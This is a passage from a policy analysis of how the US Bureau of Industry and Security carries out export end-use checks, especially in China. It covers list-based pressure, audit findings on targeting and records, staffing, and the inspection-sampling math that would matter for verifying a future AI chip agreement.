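Access had also improved in 2004, a few months after Juster threatened to license fewer exports. Although there are only two cases, they suggest that China is more willing to admit American officers when it risks losing American goods. If so, access could shrink as China learns to make more of those goods itself.

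### What reasons has China given?

In the statements that GAO recorded, the Ministry of Commerce did not reject end-use checks in principle. China's objection was about who may authorize an investigation on its territory. In March 2008 a senior ministry official told GAO that the ministry wanted on-site reviews to follow either the 2004 Understanding or a new agreement written for the validated end-user program. The 2007 announcement likewise barred foreign officials only from visits that the ministry had not approved.

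That objection is consistent with the international rule on consent, and the United States would probably object too if Chinese officials arranged directly with a company in Ohio to inspect its data center for violations of Chinese law. The ministry also had a fair complaint about the validated end-user program, because the Bureau designed a system of visits to Chinese companies, and approved the first five companies, before agreeing on the visits with the Chinese government.

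A right to consent would justify requiring an application for every visit, but it gives no particular reason to cap the number of visits each year or to end one after half a day. The ministry may have wanted to protect trade secrets or military customers, or to keep something to bargain with, but these are guesses, and its statements to GAO don't establish its motives. Those statements also came more than a decade before the halt, so they are poor evidence of why the ministry later stopped allowing checks.

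### The position in 2025 and 2026

Officers have made some checks in China since 2022, but no public figures show how freely they can make them. The annual report for fiscal year 2025 gives only a worldwide total. In July 2024, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General announced an audit of enforcement involving China. It finished the audit in June 2026, but the published version is redacted.

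The auditors concluded that the Bureau had not done enough to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. Going by Salehi's summary for companies, *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026), many of the problems were in the Bureau's own management. Salehi is a lawyer and a former inspector general of another federal agency. Managers did not consistently make sure that approved checks took place or that supervisors reviewed the results on time. The Bureau agreed with the auditors' recommendation that supervisors follow each check from approval to closure and report regularly to the Bureau's leaders on those still open.

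A check on an export to China may therefore be open because the ministry is holding it up or because somebody in the Bureau forgot to follow up. The auditors' estimate that officers verify less than 1 percent of exported items covers both the mainland and Hong Kong. If access to Hong Kong is still as easy as it was in 2003, officers may get into mainland companies even less often than the combined figure suggests.

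To judge China's cooperation, the parties to an AI agreement would need separate figures for the mainland: how many visits the Bureau requested, how many the ministry refused, how long the others took to arrange, and how much time the officers got on site. The Bureau could probably compile most of this from its files. But Commerce argued in 2008 that publishing even the number of checks would help violators, and if it still takes that view, the other parties would have to rely on confidential briefings from the United States.

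## What does the Unverified List do when a check is blocked?

The Bureau can't force its way into a foreign company, but it can use two public lists to make American supplies harder for the company to get. Being on the Unverified List adds paperwork and delay to the company's American purchases. If the host government keeps blocking the check, the Bureau can move the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American supplies almost completely. The Bureau hopes the company or its government will decide they are better off letting the officers in.

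### Grounds for listing

Under section 744.15 of the EAR, the Bureau may list a foreign party if officers can't complete a check satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control. The regulation's online text, the eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*, gives three examples: the company can't show what happened to the goods, the officers can't find the company or confirm that it exists, or the host government's lack of cooperation prevents the check.

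Like the unverified rating, the list doesn't show suppliers whether a company hid something or its government refused the visit. It gives each company's name and address. When the Bureau added 31 Chinese parties in October 2022, it gave one general reason for all of them.

### What a listed company loses

A listed company can no longer receive goods under license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export certain goods without applying for a license. The exporter must also file an electronic record of every shipment of physical goods to the company, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022). If an export needs no license, the exporter must first get a signed statement from the listed company.

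In the statement, the company declares the end use, end user and destination country. It agrees not to use or resell the goods in ways the EAR prohibit, and to hand over its export records. It also agrees to cooperate with end-use checks on any item subject to the EAR from its transactions in the last five years. The signer must have authority to legally bind the company.

The five-year promise is useful because it covers goods that the company may have bought without accepting any license conditions. But like an access condition in a license, it binds only the company, and a Chinese company would still need its government's permission to host the officers. The exporter also keeps the statement in its own files, so the Bureau may not see it unless it asks for it.

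The legal burden on a listed company is fairly light, since it can still buy American goods, but the commercial damage can be worse. The law firm Steptoe's note *Recent Unverified List (UVL) Designations in China and Elsewhere* explains that customer-screening software flags listed parties, and that many suppliers then avoid them because they aren't sure what the list means.

For AI chips, the Unverified List adds the most pressure in countries where the chip trade is otherwise freest. A listed data center company in a country where the chips need no license would have to sign the statement before each new type of purchase, and suppliers might be reluctant to deal with it. The statement is only for exports without a license, so it does not apply to advanced chips going to China, which already need a license.

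### Getting off the list

A company gets off the Unverified List by asking in writing and supplying evidence that it is genuine and reliable. The Bureau's Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement makes the final decision. Normally the Bureau has to complete a check first. If the host government won't cooperate, the eCFR text allows the Bureau, in limited circumstances, to accept another way of verifying the company.

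This exception is fairer to companies that have done nothing wrong, but if the Bureau used it often, governments could block visits and still see their companies cleared on paperwork. The regulation doesn't specify what other evidence would be enough.

### How the Entity List differs

Officials can add a company to the Entity List only if they have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. An incomplete check alone is not enough. The End-User Review Committee makes the decision, and its members come from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury.

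| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Officers could not complete a check | Specific facts point to a threat, or a significant risk of one, to US interests |
| Exports that needed no license before | Allowed once the company signs a statement | Need a license if the company's entry covers them |
| License exceptions | Not available | Not available unless the entry allows them |
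| License applications | No separate review policy | The entry sets the policy, often a presumption of denial |
| Who can remove a company | One senior Bureau official | The committee, by unanimous vote |

Under a presumption of denial, officials start by assuming they will refuse the license. The committee needs only a majority to add a company to the Entity List but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company listed after the others have changed their minds.

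### The two 60-day periods

In 2013 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that there might be no basis for putting a company on the Entity List if its own conduct had nothing to do with the failed check. In that case, a government could block a visit for years, and the company would face nothing worse than the Unverified List.

The Bureau changed this on October 7, 2022. It amended the EAR so that a company can pose a significant risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control". It gave a host government's sustained refusal to cooperate as an example. The same day, Matthew Axelrod, then the head of export enforcement, issued a memorandum that set deadlines.

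Axelrod (2023) described the policy to a House subcommittee in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*. If a government has not made a check possible within 60 days of the Bureau's request, the Bureau may put the company to be checked on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, the Bureau may put the company on the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period began on October 7, according to Akin Gump.

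Suppose that on January 1 the Bureau asks to visit a company's data center. It can start the process of adding the company to the Unverified List on March 2 and, if nothing changes, to the Entity List on May 1. Neither listing is automatic. JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notes, describes each deadline as the start of a listing process, and the committee still has to vote on the Entity List. A government can therefore delay a check for two months without consequences for the company, and for four months before the company risks losing most of its American supplies.

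### Did the pressure work on China?

On October 7 the Bureau added 31 parties to the Unverified List, all of them in China. They included the large memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), ShanghaiTech University, a number of small optics and machinery companies, and a vaccine producer in Wuhan. The Bureau had already listed 33 Chinese parties in February, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List*, but it could not yet threaten them with a 60-day deadline.

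On December 16, ten weeks after the memorandum, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) announced that it had removed 25 Chinese companies from the list after confirming that they were legitimate. The following June, Axelrod told a Senate committee that more than 90 checks had been completed in seven months, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). In December 2023 he said that the policy's first-year total was over 130, an all-time high that had cleared a backlog of more than two years.

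The policy probably did speed up the visits, though Axelrod was judging his own policy and China's easing of its pandemic rules may have helped. Easier travel alone is hard to accept as the explanation for 25 removals in ten weeks, and the companies had a strong reason to press their government for visits. Checks had been difficult to arrange before. *US Drops New Export Controls*, a note on the October rules by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes getting the Ministry of Commerce to take part in one as "challenging to say the least".

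Axelrod told the subcommittee that China had not allowed a check for more than two years before the policy. Yet the rule of October 7 also removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List, including the drug manufacturer Wuxi Biologics, because the Bureau had been able to verify them. The Bureau may have used the alternative process or relied on visits that Axelrod left out. The rule doesn't specify which, so the halt may have been less complete than the Bureau later claimed.

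The officers made 90 checks in seven months, or about 13 a month. If the total for the year was only a little over 130, they made about 40 in the remaining five months, or 8 a month. A slowdown would make sense once they had worked through the old requests, but it also means that the record total is a poor guide to how many new visits China would allow in an ordinary year.

China seems to have kept cooperating until at least April 2024. Kurland told senators that month that China had eliminated the backlog and was still cooperating, and that the Bureau had no trouble making checks anywhere in the world (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Improving Export Controls Enforcement*, 2025). He also said that most partner governments ask for a list of the companies the Bureau wants to visit, and that many send officials along. So the Bureau could have "no issues" with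 access in countries where the government, and perhaps the company, knew about every visit in advance.

According to the law firm's summary *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, however, a House committee wanted Commerce to renegotiate its end-use agreement with China or restrict exports further, because the Bureau could not conduct "meaningful" checks there. The committee and the Bureau could both be right, since officers could have completed 130 visits without enough time or freedom at each site to learn much. Axelrod gave only the total, not the ratings or the length of the visits.

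### Why did YMTC go onto the Entity List?

At first, YMTC looks like the best example of the Bureau carrying out its threat. The Bureau added it to the Unverified List on October 7, 2022, and to the Entity List 70 days later, on December 16. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Add YMTC, Other Chinese Companies to Entity List, Report Says* (2022), published on December 15, linked the expected move to the 60-day policy.

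The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2022) states that the government listed YMTC because the company might divert goods to parties already on the Entity List, including Huawei and the surveillance camera maker Hikvision. It adds that the listing was "not related to the prevention of an end-use check".

The missed deadline may still have played a part, given the timing, but the Bureau could have had enough reason to act without it. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) mentions that members of Congress had been pushing for months to get YMTC onto the Entity List before the new policy existed. The same rule added 35 other parties, nearly all Chinese, and the Bureau did not cite a blocked check for any of them. So the December listings don't show that the Bureau was willing to punish Chinese companies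 for their government's refusal, though it may not have needed to if the threat had already worked.

The Bureau moved Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes machines for producing chips, from the Unverified List to the more restrictive Entity List on the same day, for supporting China's military modernization. International Trade Insights' *BIS Adds 35 Chinese Entities to Entity List* (2022) counts 26 Chinese removals after successful verification, one more than the Bureau's 25, and Shanghai Micro Electronics is probably the extra one. If so, the Bureau put the company on the Entity List even though it had passed its check.

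A check may confirm that a company is genuine and still has its machine tools, even though other evidence shows that it supplies the military. But the pressure works only if companies believe that admitting the officers will help them. A company that expects to be added to the Entity List anyway has little reason to lobby for a visit.

### Russia

The Bureau of Industry and Security did carry out the threat against Russian companies. On December 16, 2022, it moved nine Russian parties from the Unverified List to the Entity List because it could not verify them, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). In the press release, Axelrod contrasted them with the 25 Chinese companies and blamed the listings on a host government that "persists in preventing a check". Kurland testified that by January 2024 the Bureau had moved every Russian company on the Unverified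 List to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change*.

China and Russia faced the same deadlines, but China had much more to lose. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Bureau imposed strict controls on dual-use exports to Russia and made it a policy to deny licenses for them. By October, Russian companies had already lost access to most of the American goods that being placed on the Entity List would have cut off, while Chinese companies still had a large legal trade to protect. Russia was also at war with a country the United States was arming, and would probably have kept American officials out of its factories even with more trade at stake.

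The listings may still have been useful as a warning to suppliers in other countries. They did not produce any inspections.

### How often does a failed check lead to a listing?

Outside China, the Bureau has often failed to use the Unverified List. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed checks related to Russia and Belarus, many of them on goods that might reach those countries through other countries. In fiscal year 2022, 29 of these checks ended in an unverified rating, and none led to a listing. In fiscal year 2023, the Bureau listed parties after 8 of 65 unverified checks, about 12 percent.

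| Fiscal year | Unverified checks | Checks that led to a listing |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29 | 0 |
| 2023 | 65 | 8 |
| Total | 94 | 8 |

The Bureau's guidance leaves nomination to the specialist's judgment, so negligence doesn't fully explain the low rate. But specialists told the auditors that they should have nominated parties after 19 of the checks. In one case, a company ignored the Bureau's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where the goods had supposedly gone. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody followed up, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover. The case was close to the regulation's example of a company that officers can't find, and no foreign government had interfered.

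The Bureau also failed to keep its internal Watch List up to date, although its guidance did require an entry after every unverified check. It never added 15 of the entities, added 19 only after the auditors asked, and in one case took 706 days. Officials blamed the heavy workload from the new sanctions on Russia. The Bureau has since accepted the auditors' recommendation to make its methods for nominating companies more consistent.

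These figures don't show how the 60-day policy works when a government blocks a check, because the auditors did not separate those cases from missing companies and missing goods. Fiscal year 2022 had also ended before the Bureau announced the policy. But the threat of listing deters companies only if they expect it to be carried out. A company that learned that only 8 of 94 unverified checks had led to a listing might reasonably decide to risk one.

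The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule *Revisions to the Unverified List* added 18 parties to the list: six in Finland, five in China, three in Türkiye, two in Kazakhstan, and one each in Italy and the United Kingdom. It removed five, three of them Chinese. The Finnish government has little reason to obstruct American officers, so the six Finnish parties are probably listed because Finland borders Russia and goods can pass through it. If so, the Bureau uses the list at least as much against suspicious traders in friendly countries as against governments that block checks.

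### The limits of trade pressure

The Bureau can argue that it is managing a risk when it penalizes a company whose government refused a visa, even if the penalty seems unfair. A bank may turn down a loan because it can't see the applicant's accounts, without accusing the applicant of fraud, and the Bureau may likewise withhold sensitive goods from a place it can't visit. That is a reasonable defense of withholding goods, but a less convincing one of the two-step timetable, which is meant to hurt the company enough that its government gives in.

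Whether this works depends on how much the company needs future supplies. Suppose the trade ministry blocks the check on Northgate, the invented data center company with 100 servers. If Northgate plans to buy 400 more American servers next year, it will probably plead with the ministry to allow the check. If it already has all the servers it wants, it has much less to lose, although it may still need spare parts and software.

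The company also needs some influence with its government. A ministry might listen to a large employer but ignore a small optics firm. It might also be willing to sacrifice a company to protect a secret. If Northgate's locked cage held servers for a military AI project, the government could accept the loss of Northgate's American supplies and buy through someone else.

A government can therefore cooperate selectively. It can admit officers to a hundred ordinary factories, which keeps those companies trading, and refuse the two or three visits that would reveal something serious. The number of completed checks would look excellent, but the parties to an AI agreement would care much more about the few refusals, and the penalty for each refusal would fall on one company.

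The pressure is weakest against buyers that the United States has already cut off. On the day it listed YMTC, the Bureau also added Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, to the Entity List, together with several Cambricon affiliates and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology. All of them face a presumption of denial for everything subject to the EAR. By April 2024 the Entity List included over 800 Chinese companies, according to Kurland's Senate testimony. An AI agreement would probably need to cover some of these organizations, and the Bureau can't pressure them by threatening to add them to the Entity List because they are already on it.

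The United States could instead threaten to restrict the company's suppliers, other companies in the same country or the country's exports to America. These steps would hurt more people who had nothing to do with the refusal, and would often cost American businesses sales. The target government might also retaliate.

The Bureau could instead promise to take a company off the Entity List if its government admits officers, which would give the company something to gain. But the promise would be hard to make believable, because removal takes a unanimous vote and most of these companies are listed for reasons that a successful visit would not resolve. Cambricon, for example, is listed because the committee decided that it supports China's military modernization, and finding all its servers in the right place would not disprove that.

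When the Bureau tightens export controls to keep technology from a rival, it makes inspections harder to get, because it has less trade left to threaten to withhold. The controls can still do their main job, since a company that can't buy chips has no new purchases to inspect. But the chips it bought earlier or smuggled in are still running, and the Bureau has less leverage when it asks to see them.

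## How much do the checks cover, and how reliable are the results?

A small group of export control officers makes most of the end-use checks. In fiscal year 2025, they made about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the Bureau had only 11 of these officers and one export control analyst, in ten locations.

### How many officers are there?

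There is no clear public figure for the number of officers today. In a February 2025 report on firearms exports, GAO counted 11 officer positions as of October 1, 2024, but some may have been vacant.

The number of officers abroad has probably grown since then, or soon will. In its fiscal year 2025 budget request, the Bureau asked Congress for two more positions, in Central and South America. In May 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General wrote that Congress had recently provided money specifically to hire export control officers, and the Bureau's annual report describes a "major ramp-up" in enforcement staff in 2026. Neither document gives the number of new posts. Enforcement staff also include agents and analysts who work in the United States, so a large increase in staff could add few officers abroad.

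The public figures on vacancies are also too broad. In a June 2025 report on the Bureau's workforce, GAO found that 52 of the Bureau's 585 funded positions were vacant at the end of fiscal year 2024, but did not give a separate figure for the officers. There are so few officers that one vacancy can make a big difference. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020), the Bureau then had officers in Dubai, Beijing, Hong Kong, Frankfurt, New Delhi and Singapore, and another position in Frankfurt, covering Russia and Ukraine, was vacant.

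If there were still 11 officers in fiscal year 2025, they averaged about 147 checks each, or nearly three a week. They also had to travel around their regions, write reports, organize events for foreign companies and build relationships with host governments. That pace seems manageable for short visits but would not be for thorough inspections of large data centers.

The Bureau doesn't seem to know how many officers it needs. GAO found that the Bureau had not assessed how many positions it would need for global coverage, and that its last Bureau-wide long-term workforce plan dated from 2016. Officials said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from planning beyond the next annual request. Commerce has agreed to look at both problems.

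The number of checks has still risen considerably. The table combines figures from the 2020 audit, GAO's workforce report and the Bureau's annual report.

| Fiscal year | Checks completed | License applications processed | Checks per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,033 | 24,782 | 4.2 |
| 2015 | 1,031 | 37,398 | 2.8 |
| 2017 | 1,089 | 34,142 | 3.2 |
| 2023 | 1,509 | 37,943 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 1,840 | About 30,500 (calendar year) | 6.0 |

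The last column compares two workloads. It isn't a coverage rate, because the Bureau also checks exports that needed no license. The number of checks rose by 78 percent between 2013 and 2025. The Bureau may have hired more people, officers may have worked harder, or visits may have become shorter, but the totals alone don't show which.

### Who makes the checks where there is no officer?

The firearms report is the best public account of what happens outside the officers' regions. In 2024 the State and Commerce Departments identified 36 countries where exported guns were especially likely to end up in the wrong hands. Twenty-six of them were outside the officers' regions, including most of those in Latin America and Africa.

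Officers made only about 55 percent of the 310 firearms checks in fiscal years 2021 to 2023. The Bureau's traveling Sentinel teams made another 38 percent. The teams know the export rules and how to investigate, but they usually don't know the country they are visiting. Their trips last about two weeks and generally take place between May and September, after the Bureau receives its annual budget. The Bureau wants pre-license checks done within 14 days of the request, so Sentinel teams rarely make them.

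Diplomats made the remaining 7 percent of the checks, mostly pre-license checks. Some of these diplomats worked for the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports. It also introduces American companies to foreign buyers for a fee. A commercial officer might therefore introduce a gun manufacturer to a distributor, then have to judge whether the distributor can be trusted with the guns.

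GAO found that commercial officers had made 14 firearms checks in 10 countries. In 11 of the 14, the officer making or assisting with the check was also responsible for recruiting foreign buyers for a large American gun trade show. In two cases, the officer registered the company for the show while completing the check on it. On at least two other occasions, a foreign employee of an embassy or consulate made a check alone, which the Bureau's policy forbids except in extraordinary circumstances.

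Fourteen checks is a small number, and GAO did not show that any of the ratings were wrong. The Bureau also depends on diplomats less than the firearms figures suggest, because export control officers make a much larger share of its checks overall. But most of the 14 were pre-license checks, which take place when the Bureau can still stop the shipment. The same conflict could arise with AI chips if a country without a resident officer starts building large data centers. The embassy's commercial staff would be the obvious people to ask for a quick check, but they may have helped sell the servers.

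### What share of exports does the Bureau check?

For fiscal years 2000 to 2002, GAO counted 428 completed post-shipment verifications, equal to about 6 percent of the 7,680 licenses that Commerce had approved for "countries of concern". The share of licenses checked was probably a little lower, because some of the 428 checks were on goods that had needed no license. Commerce concentrated on the more dangerous goods, and about 72 percent of the checks included "choke-point" technologies, which could significantly advance a weapons program.

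The rate for firearms was lower, with the 310 checks equal to 1.6 percent of the firearms license applications that Commerce decided in those three years. The auditors who examined fiscal years 2015 to 2017 found that the Bureau had made no on-site reviews under the validated end-user program, which covered India and China.

The best-known figure has a much larger denominator, all items exported each year. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General stated in the May 2026 audit that officers check less than 1 percent of these items, and concluded that such a low share provides no assurance that the checks are reducing the threat.

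The Bureau objected that it has no jurisdiction over most American exports, and that many others, such as farm products, aren't risky enough to justify a national security check. Many also have nothing to do with Russia or Belarus, the subject of the audit. It added that the number of checks depends on how many officers it has and its budget for Sentinel trips. The auditors replied that the Bureau still needs a systematic way to find the riskiest shipments, and that a staff shortage makes such a system more important.

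The Bureau is right that the share of all exports checked is a poor measure of coverage. Most exports are harmless, so officers could visit every suspicious buyer in the world and still check less than 1 percent of all exports. But the Bureau has not offered a better figure, such as the share of high-risk shipments that it checks. The auditors recommended that it work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, but it refused, arguing that priorities and access change and that an arbitrary target would pressure officers to rush. The auditors replied that the Bureau already sets targets for the number of checks in its annual performance plan.

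The Bureau could estimate how many high-risk shipments there are without setting officers a quota of visits. Quotas are a reasonable concern, since an officer who has to make 200 visits a year will choose easy ones. Until the Bureau makes that estimate, nobody can tell whether 1,840 checks a year is nearly enough or far too few.

The parties to an AI agreement would want to measure coverage against a different total, perhaps the number of advanced chips abroad or the number of data centers above a certain size. The annual report doesn't break down the 1,840 checks by product, so it can't be used to calculate either rate.

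### How do specialists choose what to check?

Specialists search through millions of shipping records each year, mostly by hand and with spreadsheets. A senior official compared the search to "finding a needle in a haystack".

The 2026 auditors interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks related to Russia and Belarus, and found that their methods differed considerably. One searched for exports that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Some researched the history of each company involved, and others did not mention doing this consistently. Most did not know about the Bureau's main targeting guidelines or did not use them. None had formally assessed the risks in their region. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain systems, so they worked from spreadsheets that colleagues had prepared.

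Specialists also kept no records of the analysis behind their choices. A supervisor could see that a specialist had picked a suspicious shipment to Türkiye, for example, but not which other shipments the specialist had considered and rejected.

Some variation is sensible because smuggling routes differ between regions, and an experienced specialist may notice things that aren't on a checklist. The 2020 auditors accepted this, but they were more worried that each specialist's method would be lost when that person left, and that the Bureau couldn't tell whether its checks matched its priorities. They took five of the Bureau's criteria that were easy to recognize in the data, such as product type or country, and found the checks that met them. Specialists had recorded the corresponding reason for the check no more than 66 percent of the time.

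The Bureau agreed in 2019 to write standard procedures. Later auditors found that the resulting guides had instructions for entering data but little help with finding high-risk shipments. The Bureau has since agreed to define a method for selecting checks and says it is working on automated tools, subject to funding.

There is a little evidence that crude searching has not let hundreds of obvious violations through. The 2020 auditors found that specialists did not routinely compare unlicensed exports with the Bureau's lists of restricted companies. The auditors compared the two by name and got more than 1,300 possible matches, of which the Bureau looked into 40. In 39 cases the buyer had a different address from the listed company, and the other was a possible violation that the Bureau already knew about. However, the sample is small, and a listed company could simply use another address.

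### Missing records and late follow-up

To test the quality of the records, the 2026 auditors started with all 2,988 checks in the Bureau's case system for fiscal years 2022 and 2023, of which 676 related mainly to Russia or Belarus. They reviewed 157 of these: all 38 rated unfavorable, all 94 rated unverified, and 25 rated favorable, picked using their own judgment.

In 111 of the 157 cases the auditors reviewed, or 71 percent, the case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. This percentage can't be applied to all 676 checks, because the auditors reviewed every unfavorable result but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, and they did not pick those 25 at random.

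When the auditors asked for the missing evidence, specialists found additional documents for 79 of the 111 checks. For seven checks, they found no supporting documents, not even the officer's trip report. The targeting guidelines explicitly required only a trip report in the system. So the main problem seems to have been careless filing, and the audit doesn't suggest that officers were inventing visits.

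The dates were unreliable too. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that 1,440 of the 3,106 checks completed in fiscal years 2015 to 2017 had the same opening and closing date. A check that involves a visit to a foreign company can't normally start and finish on one day, so specialists had probably entered these after the work was over. Of 39 Sentinel trips, only 10 led to a report within the required 30 days. Specialists entered the checks from seven trips more than a year after the agents returned. The auditors found no evidence of checks in 12 of the 20 countries the Bureau had targeted for Sentinel trips in fiscal year 2017. Officials said some checks never went into the system, so it is hard to know whether agents made those visits.

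The Bureau still can't easily measure how quickly it carries out checks. Its guidance allows 14 days for a pre-license check and 60 for a post-shipment verification. For firearms, pre-license checks took an average of 159 days from opening to closing and post-shipment verifications took 91, but these periods include the supervisor's review. The system doesn't record the date of the visit, so the delay could come from a government that is slow to let the officer in or from a supervisor who is slow to review the file.

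Slow follow-up can also make a good inspection useless. The 2020 auditors found 27 checks with recorded results that nobody had closed. Two of these concerned exports from 2010 and 2011, and the government generally has only five years to bring a case for an export violation. The 2026 audit found that specialists had failed to open an investigative lead after 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks, and had taken more than a year to add the company to the internal Watch List after 23 of the 94 unverified checks. An AI agreement needs someone to notice a violation in time to respond, so an officer's finding doesn't help if it sits in a trip report for a year.

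### What did officers look at during the visits?

The auditors in 2020 and 2026 mainly studied the Bureau's files. GAO did more to find out what happened during the visits. For its 2004 report, it read the reports on all 428 checks, went along on one in Russia, and visited or spoke to 25 companies that officials had checked.

The officials rated 62 of the 428 checks favorable without anyone seeing the goods. In one case, a Russian company had bought thermal imaging cameras, which can be used to inspect power lines or watch troops. The company said all but one were away being demonstrated to customers, and the agents accepted this account and rated the check favorable.

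In 104 cases, the officials went to the importer's office instead of where the goods were in use. They rated 57 of these visits favorable. An importer can show that it sold a camera to a hospital but may not know what the hospital did with it.

Officials also checked compliance with license conditions inconsistently. At 9 of the 25 companies, they had neither asked about the conditions nor tried to verify compliance. In other cases, agents had only asked the company whether it was complying.

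Agents often lacked training in the technologies they checked. GAO surveyed 35 agents, and 26 replied. Over three-quarters of those who replied had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security or several other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. Agents also seem to have been more comfortable identifying equipment than determining how it was being used. About two-thirds found it easy to assess compliance with conditions on digital computers, but about three-quarters did not find it easy for information systems, including software, or for toxic chemicals and dangerous microbes.

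Commerce agreed that officials should not have given favorable ratings in the cases GAO described. In June 2003, it had begun requiring agents to bring the license conditions on each trip and get training on the goods beforehand. By that December, two agents had received the training.

These findings are more than twenty years old, and the Bureau has probably improved since. It now stations officers in many of the places that agents used to visit on short trips. But when GAO reviewed training again for the firearms report, the Bureau still had no course for new export control officers. It relied on their earlier experience and on shadowing a colleague for a week or two. None of the four officers GAO interviewed had overlapped with the person they replaced. The written instructions dated from 2016, and the officers either hadn't heard of them or didn't find them useful.

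### Does a 20 percent failure rate show that the checks work?

In its reply to the 2026 audit, the Bureau said that "almost 20 percent" of the checks related to Russia and Belarus had been "non-favorable". It took this as evidence that the checks were effective.

The figure combines two very different results.

| Rating | Checks | Share of 676 |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 544 | 80.5% |
| Unfavorable | 38 | 5.6% |
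| Unverified | 94 | 13.9% |

Officers found signs of a violation in only 38 checks and could not complete the other 94. Some of the companies in the incomplete checks may well have been fronts for Russian buyers, and it is useful for a licensing official to learn that a supposed customer has no office. But if governments refused twice as many visits, the non-favorable rate would rise even though officers would learn less.

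Even the 5.6 percent is hard to interpret. Specialists had picked these shipments because they looked suspicious, so the rate among all buyers was probably lower. But violations may also have been common, and the specialists no better than chance at finding them. The Bureau would need a comparison group of randomly chosen buyers to show that its targeting worked, and neither the Bureau nor the auditors mention one.

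### The odds of finding a violator

Random selection makes it possible to calculate how likely inspectors are to find something. Suppose there are N sites, d of them are violating an agreement, and inspectors visit n sites chosen at random. The probability that they visit at least one violator is:

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites from N. C(N−d, n) is the number of ways to choose n sites that are all compliant. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the inspectors miss every violator, and subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that they visit at least one.

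If 10 of 1,000 sites are violators, inspectors who visit 10 sites at random have a 9.6 percent chance of visiting at least one violator. Visiting 100 sites raises the chance to 65.3 percent. If there is only one violator, inspectors who visit 100 sites have a 10 percent chance of reaching it.

But inspectors can visit a violator without noticing the violation. If they detect it with probability p on each such visit, the chance of catching at least one violator is very close to:

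1 − (1 − pn/N)^d

The table shows what happens if inspectors miss half of the violations they visit, so that p is 0.5.

| Sites visited, out of 1,000 | Visits always detect a violation | Visits detect half of violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 65.3% | 40.2% |

Inspectors who never missed a violation at a site they visited would need to visit about 260 sites to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the 10 violators. If they missed half of the violations, they would need to visit more than 500. Better training could therefore raise the chance of catching a violator as much as hundreds of extra visits would.

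The probability p that an end-use check detects a violation is unknown, and it surely varies a lot between violations. For missing equipment, it must have been close to zero in most of the 62 checks where nobody saw the goods. The Bureau could estimate p by sending a second team to some of the same sites without telling them what the first team had found.

### Targeted and random checks

Good targeting can greatly improve the odds of finding a violator. Suppose a specialist picks out 100 of the 1,000 sites as suspicious, and 5 of the 10 violators are among them. Inspectors who visit 10 of these 100 sites at random have about a 42 percent chance of reaching at least one violator, compared with 9.6 percent if they choose from the whole list. The specialist doesn't have to be very accurate, since 95 of the 100 sites are innocent. Targeting is the right approach for an agency that wants to catch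 smugglers with a small staff.

Targeting suspicious shipments can also fail completely. If none of the violators are in the suspicious group, inspectors won't find any, however many of the 100 sites they visit. A violator who learns what makes a shipment look suspicious can try to stay out of the group, for example by buying through a well-known company in a country that the specialists trust.

Targeted checks provide little information about the sites that officers don't visit. If officers visit 100 suspicious companies out of 1,000 and find violations at 6, the violation rate among all 1,000 could still be higher or lower than 6 percent. If they find no violations, the other 900 may still include violators that the specialists who chose the sites overlooked. A formal risk model wouldn't solve this on its own, because its predictions for low-risk companies would also need testing. This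 uncertainty matters less to the Bureau than it would to the parties to an AI agreement.

The Bureau could get both benefits by setting aside some of its checks for random selection. Suppose it had a complete list of buyers of advanced chips, picked 300 at random and found no violations. It could then be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the buyers on the list were committing violations that a visit would detect. Three hundred checks is about a sixth of what the Bureau did in fiscal year 2025, so this would be demanding but possible.

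The calculation works only if officers get into nearly all of the 300 sites. If governments blocked 15 visits, all 15 of those sites, or 5 percent of the sample, could be violating the agreement even if the other 285 visits found no violations.

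## What could a check on AI chips tell the parties to an AI agreement?

Even a random sample of data centers is of little use if officers can't recognize a violation when they see one. Whether they can depends on what the agreement prohibits. Seeing a server in a rack is good evidence of where it is that day, but not of what it computes or for whom.

### Where do the talks stand?

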